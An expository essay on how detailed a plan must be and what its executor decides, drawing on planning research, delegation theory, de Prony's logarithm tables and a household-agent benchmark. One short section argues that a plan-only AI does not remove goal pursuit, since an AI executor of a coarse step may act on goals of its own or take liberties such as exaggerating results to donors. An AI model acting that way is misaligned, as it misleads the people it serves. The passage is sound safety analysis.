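# How detailed an AI-generated plan must be, and what its executor is left to decide

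## What a plan step leaves undecided

A plan is a set of steps for reaching a goal, and whoever writes it need not carry it out. Builders, for example, work from an architect's drawings. Computer scientists also separate the two roles. In *Execution*, a section of a textbook on planning algorithms, LaValle (2020) describes a planner that produces a plan and a machine that takes the plan as input and runs it, and he allows for a human in either role. Today a language model can write the steps in ordinary prose and leave a person, a program, a robot or another model to carry them out. The planner is the person or system that produces the plan, and the executor is the person or system that carries it out.

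Plans vary widely in granularity, meaning how much they spell out. A very simple machine can execute a fine-grained plan, but the executor of a coarse plan has to work out what the planner wanted and then find a way to achieve it. The question is how coarse a plan can be before carrying it out requires intelligence and the pursuit of a goal.

### One step, written four ways

Almost any plan for a new venture includes the step "secure funding", which, without further detail, leaves nearly everything to the executor. It doesn't specify how much money to raise, what the money is for, or whether it should come from a grant, a loan or a sale of shares. Nor does it specify whether a warm email from a donor counts as funding secured, or whether that takes a signed agreement or cash in the account. It also leaves open whether the executor may promise the donor a seat on the board or exaggerate the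 results so far. A conscientious fundraiser would ask about some of this, but an executor that doesn't ask will decide all of it, knowingly or not.

"Apply to three foundations" is a smaller job, though the executor still picks the foundations, the sum and the wording. It also changes what counts as completing the step, which is now done once three applications are out, even if all three foundations refuse. The planner has replaced an outcome that nobody can guarantee with an act that the executor can carry out. If no money comes, the fault lies with the plan, not its execution. Much of what looks like added detail in a plan is this kind of replacement.

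The step "Submit this text on this form by this date" spares the executor from writing the text and choosing the foundation. The remaining work is small, but the executor still has to find the form, log in, work out which box the text belongs in, and decide whether a blank screen after the last click means that the application went through. If the form has a question that the text doesn't answer, the executor must either make something up or stop.

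At the finest level, the plan is a list of individual keystrokes and clicks that a macro (a recording that a computer replays) can run. The executor makes no decisions. If the foundation has moved a button since the planner made the list, the macro doesn't detect the change, so it types in the wrong box and continues to the end.

The choices that a plan leaves to its executor are the executor's discretion, and the ones above fall into four kinds:

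- **The means:** how to do it, and in what order.
- **The target:** which thing or which result the step is about (which foundations, how much money).
- **The test of success:** what counts as done, and who checks.
- **The limits:** what the executor may spend, touch, promise or risk.

Adding detail to a step doesn't settle all of these equally. "Apply to three foundations" almost completely settles how to tell when the step is done, but leaves the executor to decide what to write. Limits tend to stay unstated longest. Neither "secure funding" nor "apply to three foundations" rules out fraud, and the third version deals with it only because the planner has already written the text.

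Delegation theory has a concept similar to discretion. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), treat a task as an action paired with the result it should bring about. In "closed" delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor to perform only elementary actions. In "open" delegation, the client specifies only an abstract action or a result, and the contractor has discretion to the extent that it makes decisions about the task. They treat checking for success separately, since the client can do it, assign it to the contractor or a third party, or drop it altogether. Two executors with the same freedom over how to do a task can therefore differ greatly in how likely their mistakes are to be noticed.

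*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) arrives at a similar list by looking at failures. It examines 33 tasks in a simulated software company and groups the missing information that made AI agents fail or diverge under four headings: goal, constraint, input and context. These roughly match the four kinds of discretion. "Goal" combines target and test, and "constraint" covers limits and some of the means. "Input" is mostly a matter of target, as when an executor is told to use "the latest dataset" but not which one that is. "Context" is different because it covers what an executor needs to know to make the other choices well, such as who "the team" is or what a piece of office jargon means.

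They then deleted such information from tasks that agents could otherwise do. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, the model Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task at least once in three tries when the instructions were complete. It solved 60.5% with one piece of information missing and 38.7% with two missing. Part of that drop comes from how the test set was chosen, since half of it consisted of variants that agents had already failed in every trial. Letting the model question a simulated user recovered 41.9 points in the two-piece case. Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can do more harm than missing information. An agent told to use "the file" often made a confident wrong guess, whereas omitting the reference might have prompted it to ask.

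### What counts as a single action

A primitive action is one that the executor can perform without further planning. A refinement is one way of turning an abstract step into primitive actions. The step "Secure funding" has a vast number of refinements, while a list of keystrokes has only one, which is the list itself.

*The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) uses a trip from Trento to Canberra to show that refinement continues long after planning seems finished. "Take the train" breaks down into buying a ticket, finding the platform, getting there, waiting, finding the right carriage and finding the seat. Sitting down is primitive, since the traveller does it without reasoning about it. The other example is the car port at Bremen, where a six-step plan covers the operation: unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver. The paper calls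 this plan obvious and sees no need to generate it by machine, since anyone can write it by hand and it never changes. All the difficulty is in refining steps such as "store", which has to become registering a particular car and moving it to whichever area is free, while ships arrive late and cars get damaged.

"Store" is a single action at the top of that system and a complex task one level down. The same goes for people. Submitting a grant form is one action for a grants officer who does it every week. For a first-time applicant, it may be a small project that includes registering the organisation, finding its accounts and learning what the foundation means by overheads. How fine-grained a plan is therefore depends on who carries it out. US Department of Energy guidance on chemical processes, in *Corresponding Doe Programs And Requirements*, sets the level of detail for procedures by reference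 to an experienced operator. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that experienced people give their juniors under-specified requests because they wrongly assume the juniors know more than they do. They expect AI systems that delegate work to make similar mistakes.

A plan can, however, include several methods without leaving the choice to anyone. GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules) is a technique for describing how people use computers. *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* explains that when a goal has more than one method, selection rules determine which one to use based on context. For example, the instruction "If the form is online, paste the text; if it is on paper, print it" includes two methods but allows no discretion over which to use.

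### Running blind

In open-loop execution, the executor runs the steps as written, whatever happens. In closed-loop execution, it chooses each action based on what it has observed so far. The macro is open-loop, and so is a recipe if the cook never looks in the oven. LaValle (2020), in *8.1 Motivation*, says that most problems in the physical world need some feedback, because nobody can fully predict what state the world will be in at the next action. Ghallab and colleagues go further and expect open-loop execution only in exceptional circumstances.

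How much a plan step leaves undecided is separate from whether the plan itself changes. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes a web agent in which one language model writes a plan once, from the task and a picture of the opening page. Another model then picks every low-level action after looking at the current state of the browser, so execution is closed-loop even though the plan is fixed. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) contrasts a plan fixed in advance with one that the agent updates after each step, so that feedback can change the plan as well as the actions.

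An executor can also use feedback without much intelligence, as a thermostat does. LaValle describes feedback plans that give an action for every state the executor might be in, so it only has to identify its state and look up the action. In principle, a planner could remove all discretion this way and still cope with surprises. But Chapman, replying in *AI Magazine* to Matthew Ginsberg's critique of such "universal plans", reports Ginsberg's objection that they grow exponentially with the domain. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts make more than a billion possible situations. A lookup table is therefore practical for a thermostat but not for a fundraising campaign, unless someone finds a way to compress it.

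### A program or a set of directions

*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988), a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is still the best explanation of why it matters whether a plan is fine or coarse. It contrasts two views of what it means to use a plan.

On the plan-as-program view, a plan is an effective procedure, a finite set of exact instructions that one can follow without insight or ingenuity. Its parts are primitives such as PUT-ON(x,y), combined in a formal language. On this view, "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb". The executor is a simple, fixed interpreter like the one that runs a computer program. Its only information about the domain is what the plan contains. It checks the conditions the planner listed for monitoring, and it never fills a gap, swaps a step or changes the order. When it runs into a problem, it returns control to the planner.

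On the plan-as-communication view, using a plan is like following directions from a friend. The user decides what to do as they go, using the plan as one resource along with their surroundings, the available tools and what they already know.

Agre and Chapman give four reasons for doubting that plans are programs. One is that such plans would be hard to produce. Planning would be automatic programming, which involves undecidable problems, and Chapman had shown that the search quickly gets harder as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. This counts against a general-purpose method for producing such plans, but it doesn't show that any particular plan is impossible to produce.

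A plan step also leaves open how to respond when circumstances change. Suppose you are going to the kitchen for a pen. A closed kitchen door is a contingency, and a pen lying on a desk just outside is an opportunity. A planner that anticipates the closed door can add a branch for it. Opportunities are much harder to list in advance, and an interpreter that doesn't check for them will walk past the pen.

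Their third reason is that a dumb executor needs everything spelled out, including decisions that it could make better on the spot. The standard remedy is a library of subplans, each with a contract that fixes what it will deliver, so that the planner can work in large units. Agre and Chapman doubt that this works in complex domains, because a subplan must deliver what its contract specifies whatever the circumstances. The Bremen system is one answer to that doubt, but it gives up the dumb executor, because its components plan and refine while the work is going on.

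Finally, someone has to connect the words of the plan to things in the world. PUT-ON(A,B) is useless to an interpreter that can't tell which block is A. They concede that this is easy if every object carries a bar code, but harder with suitcases at an airport or cars in a car park. The concession deserves more weight than they give it, because it means that one can also make an executor's job easier by changing the world instead of the plan. Ghallab and colleagues observe that engineers did this for machines with a single task or a fixed environment, and call it wise.

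Agre and Chapman illustrate the communication view with a walk from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away, by a route that is hard to describe without a map. They gave three people who didn't know the area a single sentence of directions, and all three got there. The sentence left out a lot. It named Essex Street, which had no sign near the crossing. "Up the hill" worked because only one hill is visible from that spot. The walkers had to get round a fence that the directions didn't mention, and not mistake a driveway or a parking lot for the "first right". They also had to know how to cross a road, how to recognise a subway station, and when to ignore the directions because the pavement was full of slush or dangerous-looking people.

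So on the communication view, the executor needs everyday skills, enough shared background to see what the author must have meant, and a readiness to depart from the words. Agre and Chapman's videotapes of people playing cooperative arcade games show players departing from instructions without anyone treating it as disobedience. When one player called "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left at once. She might wait for a doorway, or first turn right to shoot a monster that would otherwise attack her from behind. If there was no left turn but an obvious right one, she might take "left" as a slip of the tongue.

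The example of three walkers and one route shows little more than that people can use very coarse plans. Agre and Chapman also suggest a larger claim, that all plans rest on an endless list of shared understandings. The macro looks like a counterexample because it runs without any understanding, although whoever recorded it relied on the web page not changing.

In 1988, Agre and Chapman could point to people who followed loose directions, but their own program, Pengi, played a video game without using plans at all. Language models can now either follow a plan exactly or interpret it. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), a small model called Qwen3-8B carries out the planned actions and arguments strictly in order, which is close to plan-as-program even though the interpreter is a language model. In *RunAgent* (2026), the executor interprets steps written in plain language and, where the plan doesn't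 specify, decides whether to write code for a step or let a language model handle it. An executor that can interpret a plan may be allowed to do so or required to follow it exactly.

### Where the goal pursuit goes

This matters for an idea that has some appeal in AI safety, that a system which only outputs plans is safer than one that acts. Eric Drexler's proposal for AI planning services is a version of it. Such a system sends no emails and moves no money, but if its plan contains the step "secure funding", whoever carries out that step must set subgoals, try things, notice when they fail and try something else until the money arrives. The executor is then pursuing the goal in the planner's place. That may be what everyone wanted if the executor is a person, but if it is another AI system, most of the original worry about an AI that acts remains.

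How much freedom an executor gets depends only partly on how detailed its task is. Tomašev and colleagues list granularity and autonomy as different dimensions of delegation. An executor given a coarse objective may have to break it down further, but the delegator can still be more or less prescriptive about how it pursues the parts. Falcone and Castelfranchi likewise separate planning autonomy, where the contractor chooses its own plan for a goal someone else has set, from goal autonomy, where it has goals of its own. A step like "Secure funding" requires only planning autonomy, though it leaves an executor with its own goals plenty of room to pursue them.

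"Interpretation" also covers three different things that an executor may need. One is search, which means finding a way to reach a stated result. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that open delegation always leaves some search to the contractor, who is given only the result and must at least look for a plan. How hard the search is depends partly on a step's width, the number of facts about the world that the executor must track at once. Another is feedback, information about what has happened so far. The last is judgment about what the author wanted where the plan's wording leaves this unclear. An executor can have one of these without the others, as a route-finding program searches without judging what an author wanted, and a thermostat uses feedback without searching.

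All three can come up in one small step. Suppose the executor pastes the text into the foundation's form, but the text is 2,400 characters long and the form accepts only 2,000. Noticing the error message takes feedback. Finding cuts that bring the text under the limit takes search, and a crude program could do it by dropping sentences until the text fit. But neither more search nor another look at the form will settle whether to cut the paragraph on the budget or the one on the founder's record, or whether the author would rather send a mangled application than miss the deadline. To decide that, the executor has to know what the application was for, or ask.

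## Human computers who worked from fixed rules

The clerks who calculated France's logarithm tables in the 1790s didn't need to know what their work was for. They added and subtracted numbers on sheets that other people had laid out. The word "computer" then meant a person who did this kind of work. These computers are the classic example of executors who decide nothing, although the surviving sheets suggest that someone decided a little more than the usual account describes.

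### De Prony's three groups

Astronomers and surveyors depended on logarithm tables, which let them multiply by adding. Revolutionary France adopted a decimal division of the right angle, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. In 1793 the government asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who ran the national land survey, for new ones. It also wanted the logarithms of whole numbers up to 200,000, twice as far as the largest tables then went. De Prony wrote in 1824, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, that he couldn't have hoped to finish in his lifetime by the old methods. After opening a second-hand copy of Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the passage on pin-making, he decided to manufacture logarithms as others manufactured pins.

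De Prony divided the work among three groups. A handful of mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas and calculated some basic constants. Seven or eight experienced calculators put numbers into the formulas and wrote the starting line of each sheet. The third group filled in the lines below. They had to be able to add, subtract and write legible figures, but by de Prony's account nearly all of them did not understand the theory behind their work. Each did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day.

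De Prony said the third group had 70 or 80 people. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, concluded from the payrolls that it probably never had more than 20 or 25. He also thinks historians have exaggerated the story that its members were hairdressers who had lost their trade in the Revolution, since perhaps only two or three were.

### Extending a table by adding

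People who could only add and subtract were able to produce logarithms because of the method of differences. The English mathematician Charles Babbage, in a letter of 1822 about his plan to mechanise such work, described testing a small calculating engine on the formula x² + x + 41. Its first few values look like this:

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
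| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | |
| 4 | 61 | | |

Each first difference is the gap between one value and the next, and each second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next. Going from x to x + 1 raises the value by 2x + 2, so the first differences rise by 2 each time and the second difference is always 2. A worker who knows none of this can still extend the table by addition, without squaring anything. The worker adds 2 to the latest first difference, 8, to get 10, then adds 10 to the latest value, 61, to get 71. Repeating the steps gives 10 + 2 = 12 and 71 + 12 = 83. Babbage's engine produced thirty numbers of this table in two and a half minutes.

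The Computer History Museum's *How it Works* explains that the method works for any polynomial, with more columns of differences for higher powers. Logarithms are harder because their differences never settle to a constant. But over a short enough stretch, the fourth, fifth or sixth difference changes so little that one can treat it as fixed. Someone has to decide which difference to fix and how long the stretch may be. For most of the logarithms of numbers, the stretch was 200 lines, after which the second group supplied a newly calculated starting line.

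Someone also had to decide how many digits each column needed, because small errors grow as the calculation moves down the table. By the formula Roegel gives, an error in the starting second difference grows 19,900-fold by the last of 200 lines, and an error in the starting third difference grows 1,313,400-fold. Each column of differences therefore carried more decimal places than the column to its left.

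By the time a sheet reached the third group, the first two had chosen the function, the formula, the starting values, the number of columns, the number of digits in each and where to stop. The printed forms for the logarithms even had the operation at the head of each column, as "Addit" or "Soust" (add or subtract). The second group also checked the results, so the third didn't have to judge whether its work was correct.

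In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, Babbage argued that dividing the work saved money because an employer could buy exactly as much skill as each process needed, and never pay an accomplished mathematician to add. He had already gone further in the 1822 letter, where he proposed giving the second group's numbers to an engine instead of to the third group. By his count, this would cut the staff from 96 to 12.

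### What the sheets left open

Roegel concludes from the manuscripts that even adding and subtracting left a good deal unspecified, and rounding is his clearest example. Each column has more decimal places than the one to its left, so a worker who subtracts one from the other has to do something with the extra digits. At 151,600 in the table of logarithms, the third difference is 24929 and the fourth is 49, which here means 0.49 of a unit in the third-difference column. A worker could follow the instruction to subtract either by rounding first, which means subtracting 0 on every line and never changing the third difference, or by keeping the extra digits, which gives 24928.51 and then 24928.02.

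The computers usually rounded first, but Roegel finds both methods in the manuscripts, with no clear rule for choosing between them. He suggests that computers in the second or third group may have taken some initiatives, which were kept if they gave better results, as they often would have. In his reconstruction of the stretch that ends at the logarithm of 12,000, rounding first gives 4750 as the last four of the 14 decimals, while carrying one extra digit gives 4762, which is exactly right. De Prony was aiming for only 12 correct decimals, so either answer would have been accurate enough.

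Deciding when a result was good enough also took some judgment. In places, someone pasted a strip of paper over the last lines of a stretch and recalculated them backwards from the next starting line, apparently because the first attempt had ended too far from it. Roegel tried to determine how large a mismatch prompted this but couldn't.

De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people with "the most limited intelligence". If a sheet already contained every decision, a clever worker could only do worse by departing from it. But de Prony gives no figures, and the manuscripts don't settle whether he was right. The more skilled second group probably calculated the first 10,000 logarithms, and the two independent copies of those disagree badly. In one range, they differ on 114 of 120 values. But Roegel also thinks that nobody compared the copies properly, which could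 explain the disagreement even if skilled people don't make worse computers.

### An executor with no authority to deviate

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Alan Turing described this kind of worker mathematically. In his account, a person calculating looks at a few symbols on squared paper and is in one of a finite number of "states of mind". The symbols and the state together determine what the person writes, where they look next and which state follows. Turing then showed that a written note could replace the state of mind. The person can stop at any point and forget everything, as long as they leave a note explaining how to continue. A stranger could then carry on from the note, because everything the executor needs to know is on paper.

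In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing explained digital computers by comparing them to a human computer, who follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The rules come in a book, which is changed whenever he starts a new job, and he has an unlimited supply of paper.

A method that such a person could follow is an effective procedure, and the plan-as-program view takes every plan to be one. Jack Copeland gives the standard definition in his entry on the Church–Turing thesis in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The method must consist of a finite set of exact instructions that call for no ingenuity. It must produce the desired result in a finite number of steps, provided nobody makes an error, and a human being must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.

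Extending the table of x² + x + 41 by a stated number of lines meets all of these conditions. De Prony's rounding doesn't, because the instructions weren't exact. Rounding a number takes no ingenuity, but the worker still had a choice to make, so a step can be very easy without being fully specified. The definition doesn't limit the ingenuity that goes into finding the procedure.

### How simple the parts have to be

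Daniel Dennett used a similar division of labour in *Brainstorms* (1978) to address a problem in explaining minds. A psychologist who explains sight by positing a homunculus, an inner agent that looks at pictures in the head, hasn't explained sight, because the homunculus must itself be able to see. Dennett argued that a theory can include homunculi as long as each is stupider than the whole it helps to explain. The theorist divides the clever agent's job among several less clever ones, divides their jobs again, and stops at parts that do something like answering yes or no, which a machine can do. Until then, the theory relies on intelligence it hasn't yet explained, which Dennett called a loan of intelligence.

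By this standard, a planner can stop adding detail once a machine could do every step, because the plan then needs no intelligence from its executor. The third group's sheets nearly reached that point, as Babbage's engine shows. Producing the tables as a whole still took intelligence, because de Prony broke only the lowest level of the work into simple steps and needed people like Legendre at the top. Dennett would want their work broken down too, because he is looking for a complete explanation of intelligence. A planner doesn't need one, and can put any amount of intelligence into the plan as long as the executor doesn't have to supply any.

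### Whether any rule fixes its own application

A well-known argument by Ludwig Wittgenstein implies that there is no such stopping place. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he was going on in the same way. The first differences of x² + x + 41 form this same series, and the terms 2, 4, 6, 8 do not rule out the pupil's version. The teacher can add a second rule about how to apply the first, but the pupil may interpret that one in an unexpected way too.

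In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke illustrated the problem with an operation he called "quus". It gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If a person has never added a number of 57 or more, their past sums don't show whether they meant plus or quus. If every instruction needs interpreting, then even those of de Prony's computers who did the most mechanical work were interpreting their instructions, and adding detail to a plan will never remove the need for interpretation.

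A thing can respond to a symbol without interpreting it. In a difference engine, a wheel set to 2 moves the next wheel on by two places. This happens mechanically, so there is no interpretation that could be mistaken. People can work this way too. A practised clerk who is adding 2 each time writes 12 after 10 without choosing between interpretations of the rule. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and he looked for it in training and custom.

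Kripke argued that a machine's movements alone don't determine which of them are correct. A real engine has a limited number of wheels, and its parts bend and jam. If a worn tooth makes it show 1004 after 1000, calling that a fault presupposes that somebody meant it to add 2. That seems right, but an executor can do its job without knowing what makes a result correct. The people who built the engine or wrote the plan set the standard for judging its steps.

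Both copies of the French tables have the same wrong digit in the logarithm of 1082, an 8 in place of a 7. Henry Briggs's seventeenth-century tables had a different digit, and de Prony trusted the 8 enough to blame Briggs's tables for the discrepancy. Nothing on either sheet marked the 8 as a mistake, and seeing that it was wrong required knowing what a logarithm is, which the third group did not need to know for their work.

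### Paper and digits

De Prony's computers could work with little knowledge because nothing on the paper changed unless they changed it. All the inputs were on the sheet before the first subtraction, so no new information could make a later step inappropriate, and each step needed only two numbers, both visible on the sheet. People who write plans for spacecraft can't count on any of these conditions.

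Mistakes were also easy to find. Suppose a worker extending x² + x + 41 adds 8 and 2 and gets 11. The next value comes out as 72 instead of 71, and the one after that as 85 instead of 83. The error grows by one with every line, so it shows up in the last line. Babbage planned to check each page of his engine's output by comparing its last value with one calculated beforehand. If the two disagreed, he would run the page again rather than look for the cause, and lose only a few hours of machine time.

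A check on the last line misses a slip that the worker writes on one line but doesn't carry into the next. De Prony therefore had every calculation done twice, by different people, and the two sets compared. When the sheets differed, somebody redid one of them. This catches slips, but not errors that both sets share. Roegel finds many of the same errors and oddities in both surviving copies. He also quotes Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 that three or more of de Prony's computers, working separately, had sometimes returned the same wrong number. If the formula or the starting line was wrong, even a computer who made no slips would carry the error down the whole sheet.

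## A shoe-cleaning task with instructions at several levels of detail

De Prony's sheets came at one level of detail, a single addition or subtraction per line. To see what an executor has to take over as a plan gets less detailed, we need the same task written at several levels and a way to measure the gap between them. Researchers in automated planning have both for small tasks in simulated worlds. Their measure is width, the number of facts an executor must track together to get from the start of a step to its end.

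### From one coarse step to single moves

A hierarchical planner starts with an abstract step, replaces it with a few smaller ones, and keeps replacing until only primitive actions remain. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Policies by Iteratively Reducing the Width of Sketch Rules*, describe how a program can learn such replacements from small examples, so that each round of smaller steps has a lower width than the one before. (This is Dominik Drexler, not the Eric Drexler who proposed planning services.)

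Their main example is a delivery robot on a grid. It can move one square at a time, pick up a package and put it down, and it has to bring every package to a target square, one by one. They write the job at four levels, and the width falls at each:

| Instruction | Width |
|---|---|
| Deliver all the packages | No upper limit |
| Deliver one more package | 2 |
| Get hold of a package; deliver the one you are holding | 1 |
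| Move a square closer to the nearest package; pick it up; move a square closer to the target; put it down | 0 |

Delivering all the packages has no fixed width because each extra package adds another thing to track. Delivering one package has width 2 because the robot's position and the package's position both matter. Reaching a package requires tracking only the robot's position.

A step has width 0 if it takes at most one action. Drexler and colleagues call the rules at this level "executable", although a rule may still leave a choice between actions. For example, if two neighbouring squares are equally close to the package, the robot may move to either.

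The four instructions in the bottom row work for any number of packages on a grid of any size. This partly answers Ginsberg's objection that universal plans grow exponentially with the domain. The robot needs only four rules and a few features of the current arrangement, such as the distance to the nearest undelivered package, rather than a table entry for every possible arrangement. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, prove a general version of this. Dividing a class of problems into steps of width 0, without ever returning to an earlier situation, is equivalent to having a policy that solves them, meaning a rule for what to do next in every situation that comes up. The plan is shorter partly because the robot's sensors and software do more, since they have to work out the distance to the nearest undelivered package before every move.

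### What the shoe-cleaner has to track

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, use width to compare instructions for household tasks in a simulated home. In their running example, an agent has to clean a number of shoes with a rag, which it must first find and soak at a sink. They go through the job stage by stage and list what the agent has to track at each. With two shoes, the list looks like this:

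| Stage | Facts to track together | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the rag | Distance to the rag | 1 |
| Pick up the rag | Distance to the rag | 1 |
| Walk to the sink | Holding the rag; distance to the sink | 2 |
| Turn on the tap | Holding the rag; at the sink | 2 |
| Soak the rag | Holding the rag; at the sink; tap on | 3 |
| Clean the first shoe | Holding the rag; rag wet; distance to the shoe | 3 |
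| Clean the second shoe | The same three, plus first shoe clean | 4 |
| Put the rag on the floor | First shoe clean; second shoe clean; where the rag is | 3 |

The width of a whole instruction is the largest number of facts at any step, so "clean the two shoes" has width 4. Each additional shoe adds one fact, that the previous shoe is already clean. Cleaning k shoes as a single instruction therefore has width k + 2, or 12 for ten shoes.

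These numbers are for one long job done from the beginning. If the executor is already at the sink with the rag in its hand and the tap running, soaking the rag takes one action, and "soak the rag" has width 0. For an executor across the room with no rag, the same instruction has width 3. Width depends on the distance between where the executor starts and where the step ends, so it can't be determined from the wording alone.

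A task's width also depends on how someone describes the world. Bonet and Geffner give the example of a robot crossing an empty grid to reach a certain square. The task has width 1 if every square has its own name, but width 2 if the description gives the robot's row and column separately. Widths can only be compared when they come from the same set of facts, so Huang and colleagues use one set for all their tasks.

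A planner can keep the width from growing with the number of shoes without specifying every action. If it gives the instruction "clean one more shoe" again after each shoe, the width, by the same count, never exceeds 3. Replacing "deliver all the packages" with "deliver one more package" works the same way. The executor still has to find the rag, the sink and the shoe by itself, but it no longer has to plan for all the shoes at once.

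### Why the search grows so fast

Width matters because it limits how much searching an executor might have to do. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) introduced it together with a simple search procedure. The program simulates every possible action from the present situation, then does the same from each resulting situation, and so on. It discards any situation that contains nothing new, so that the search doesn't go on forever.

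A setting determines which situations count as new. At setting 1, a situation is new if it makes a fact true for the first time in the search. At setting 2, it is enough for two facts to be true together for the first time, and at setting 3, three facts.

The walk to the sink shows why the setting matters. Early in the search, the program tries walking to the sink empty-handed and, separately, picking up the rag, so "at the sink" and "holding the rag" are no longer new facts. When it later tries carrying the rag to the sink, a search at setting 1 discards the attempt because no new fact becomes true along the way. A search at setting 2 keeps it because the two facts have never been true together. Bonet and Geffner prove that if a step has width k, a search at setting k is certain to find the shortest way to complete it.

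The amount of searching depends on how many combinations of facts might turn out to be new. Huang and colleagues describe their household tasks with 166 features. Some of these are distances or counts, but treating them all as yes/no facts gives a rough estimate of the number of combinations. There are 166 single facts, 13,695 pairs (166 × 165 ÷ 2) and 748,660 triples. At width 4 there are about 30.5 million combinations, and at width 5 close to a billion. In general, with N facts and width k, the search may have to examine up to N to the power k situations, so it grows exponentially with the width.

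Even so, steps of small width need little search. Those 166 facts allow 2 to the power 166 situations, a number with 50 digits, but a step of width 2 needs a search through a few tens of thousands at most. The search also doesn't estimate which actions are promising, and only checks whether it has reached the goal. An executor can therefore work out a step of width 1 or 2 without any insight into the task, provided it knows what each of its actions does and can try them in simulation. Trying them in a real hallway would be different, because some results, such as a spilled bucket, can't be undone.

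Many of the standard test problems are this easy when the goal is a single fact. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) puts the width of most such problems at two or less. In a toy world of stacked blocks, Bonet and Geffner find that clearing the top of one block has width 1 and putting one particular block on another has width 2. Rearranging all the blocks into a given pattern has no limit on its width, assuming the computer science conjecture that P and NP differ is true.

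Planners usually handle a goal with several parts by achieving the parts one at a time, which works only if the parts can be put in a sensible order. An agent that has to clean the shoes and leave the rag on the floor should clean the shoes first, because it needs the rag to clean them. *Planning for Novelty* (2021), a survey of this research, cites Lipovetzky's suggestion that planning problems are hard either because the individual goals have high width or because the goals are difficult to put in order. A planner who writes the steps in a workable order therefore removes one of these difficulties for the executor, even if each step is still coarse.

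Width doesn't measure how long a job takes. Bonet and Geffner mention that some ways of dividing up the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, produce an exponential number of subproblems. De Prony's third group worked through very long jobs, though no single line required any search.

### Training agents on fine and coarse instructions

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark to study whether any of this affects how well an agent follows instructions. It has 20 household tasks and 803 problem instances. The shortest task, opening every package in the room, takes about 10 actions, and the longest, setting three candles on every table, takes about 165.

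For each task, the researchers wrote a set of very fine rules by hand, most of which take a single action to carry out. They then merged neighbouring rules into coarser ones, which give only the starting condition and the change to be made by the end, and used a planning program to check that these still led to the goal. A template turned the rules into English. One fine instruction is to pick up plate 3 when the agent is already standing at it. A coarse one is to "reduce the count of teapot not on stove". The coarse instructions average about 34 words, not much shorter than the fine ones at 41, because every instruction begins by restating the situation.

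A separate program, the instructor, monitors the simulation and gives the agent whichever instruction currently applies. Even when the instructions are coarse, this leaves the agent much less to decide, because the instructor selects the next part of the job and detects when it is finished. The agent still chooses how to carry out each instruction and, to a small extent, what to act on, such as which plate to put away first.

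The executors were vision-language-action models, which take an image and an instruction and output actions. All used the same base model, with about 7 billion parameters, but decoded its output into actions in one of three ways. One method produced actions in sequence, one built up a block of actions by diffusion, and one produced actions in a single pass.

The researchers first trained agents on a mixture of all the instructions and compared four candidate measures of granularity: the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of objects mentioned, the number of action verbs, and width. They grouped the test runs by how many instructions the agent received. Only width correlated negatively with success in every group, and its correlation was -0.263 in runs with one to five instructions. The number of action verbs correlated positively with success in some groups and negatively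 in others, and the number of tokens correlated significantly with success only in the longest runs.

A correlation of -0.263 is weak. Width accounts for about 7% of the variation in success, so other factors explain most of what makes a task hard for these agents. Comparing the measures is still useful because word count, the obvious way to judge how detailed a plan is, predicted very little in this experiment.

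The researchers then trained separate agents on fine, medium and coarse instructions and tested each on the kind it had learned. Success was high with fine instructions, fell with medium ones and rose again with coarse ones. This U-shape appeared with all three decoding methods. It suggests that success depended on more than how much planning an instruction left to the agent, since otherwise the coarse-trained agents should have done worst.

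### Agents that follow the room instead of the words

Huang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the agents having learned to mostly ignore the instructions. A coarse instruction covers many fine ones, so it is easier to guess from the image alone. If the image shows a teapot on the counter and a bare stove, the instruction is probably to put the teapot on the stove. To check this, they trained a model to predict the instruction from the image, and its error was 40% lower for coarse instructions than for fine ones. An agent trained on coarse instructions can therefore learn what to do in each kind of room while paying little attention to the text.

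When the agents received no instructions after training, those trained on fine instructions lost 36.3 percentage points of success, while those trained on coarse ones lost 20.0. The coarse-trained agents succeeded 12.8% of the time with no language at all and 15.6% with only a statement of the overall goal, so knowing the goal added only 2.8 points.

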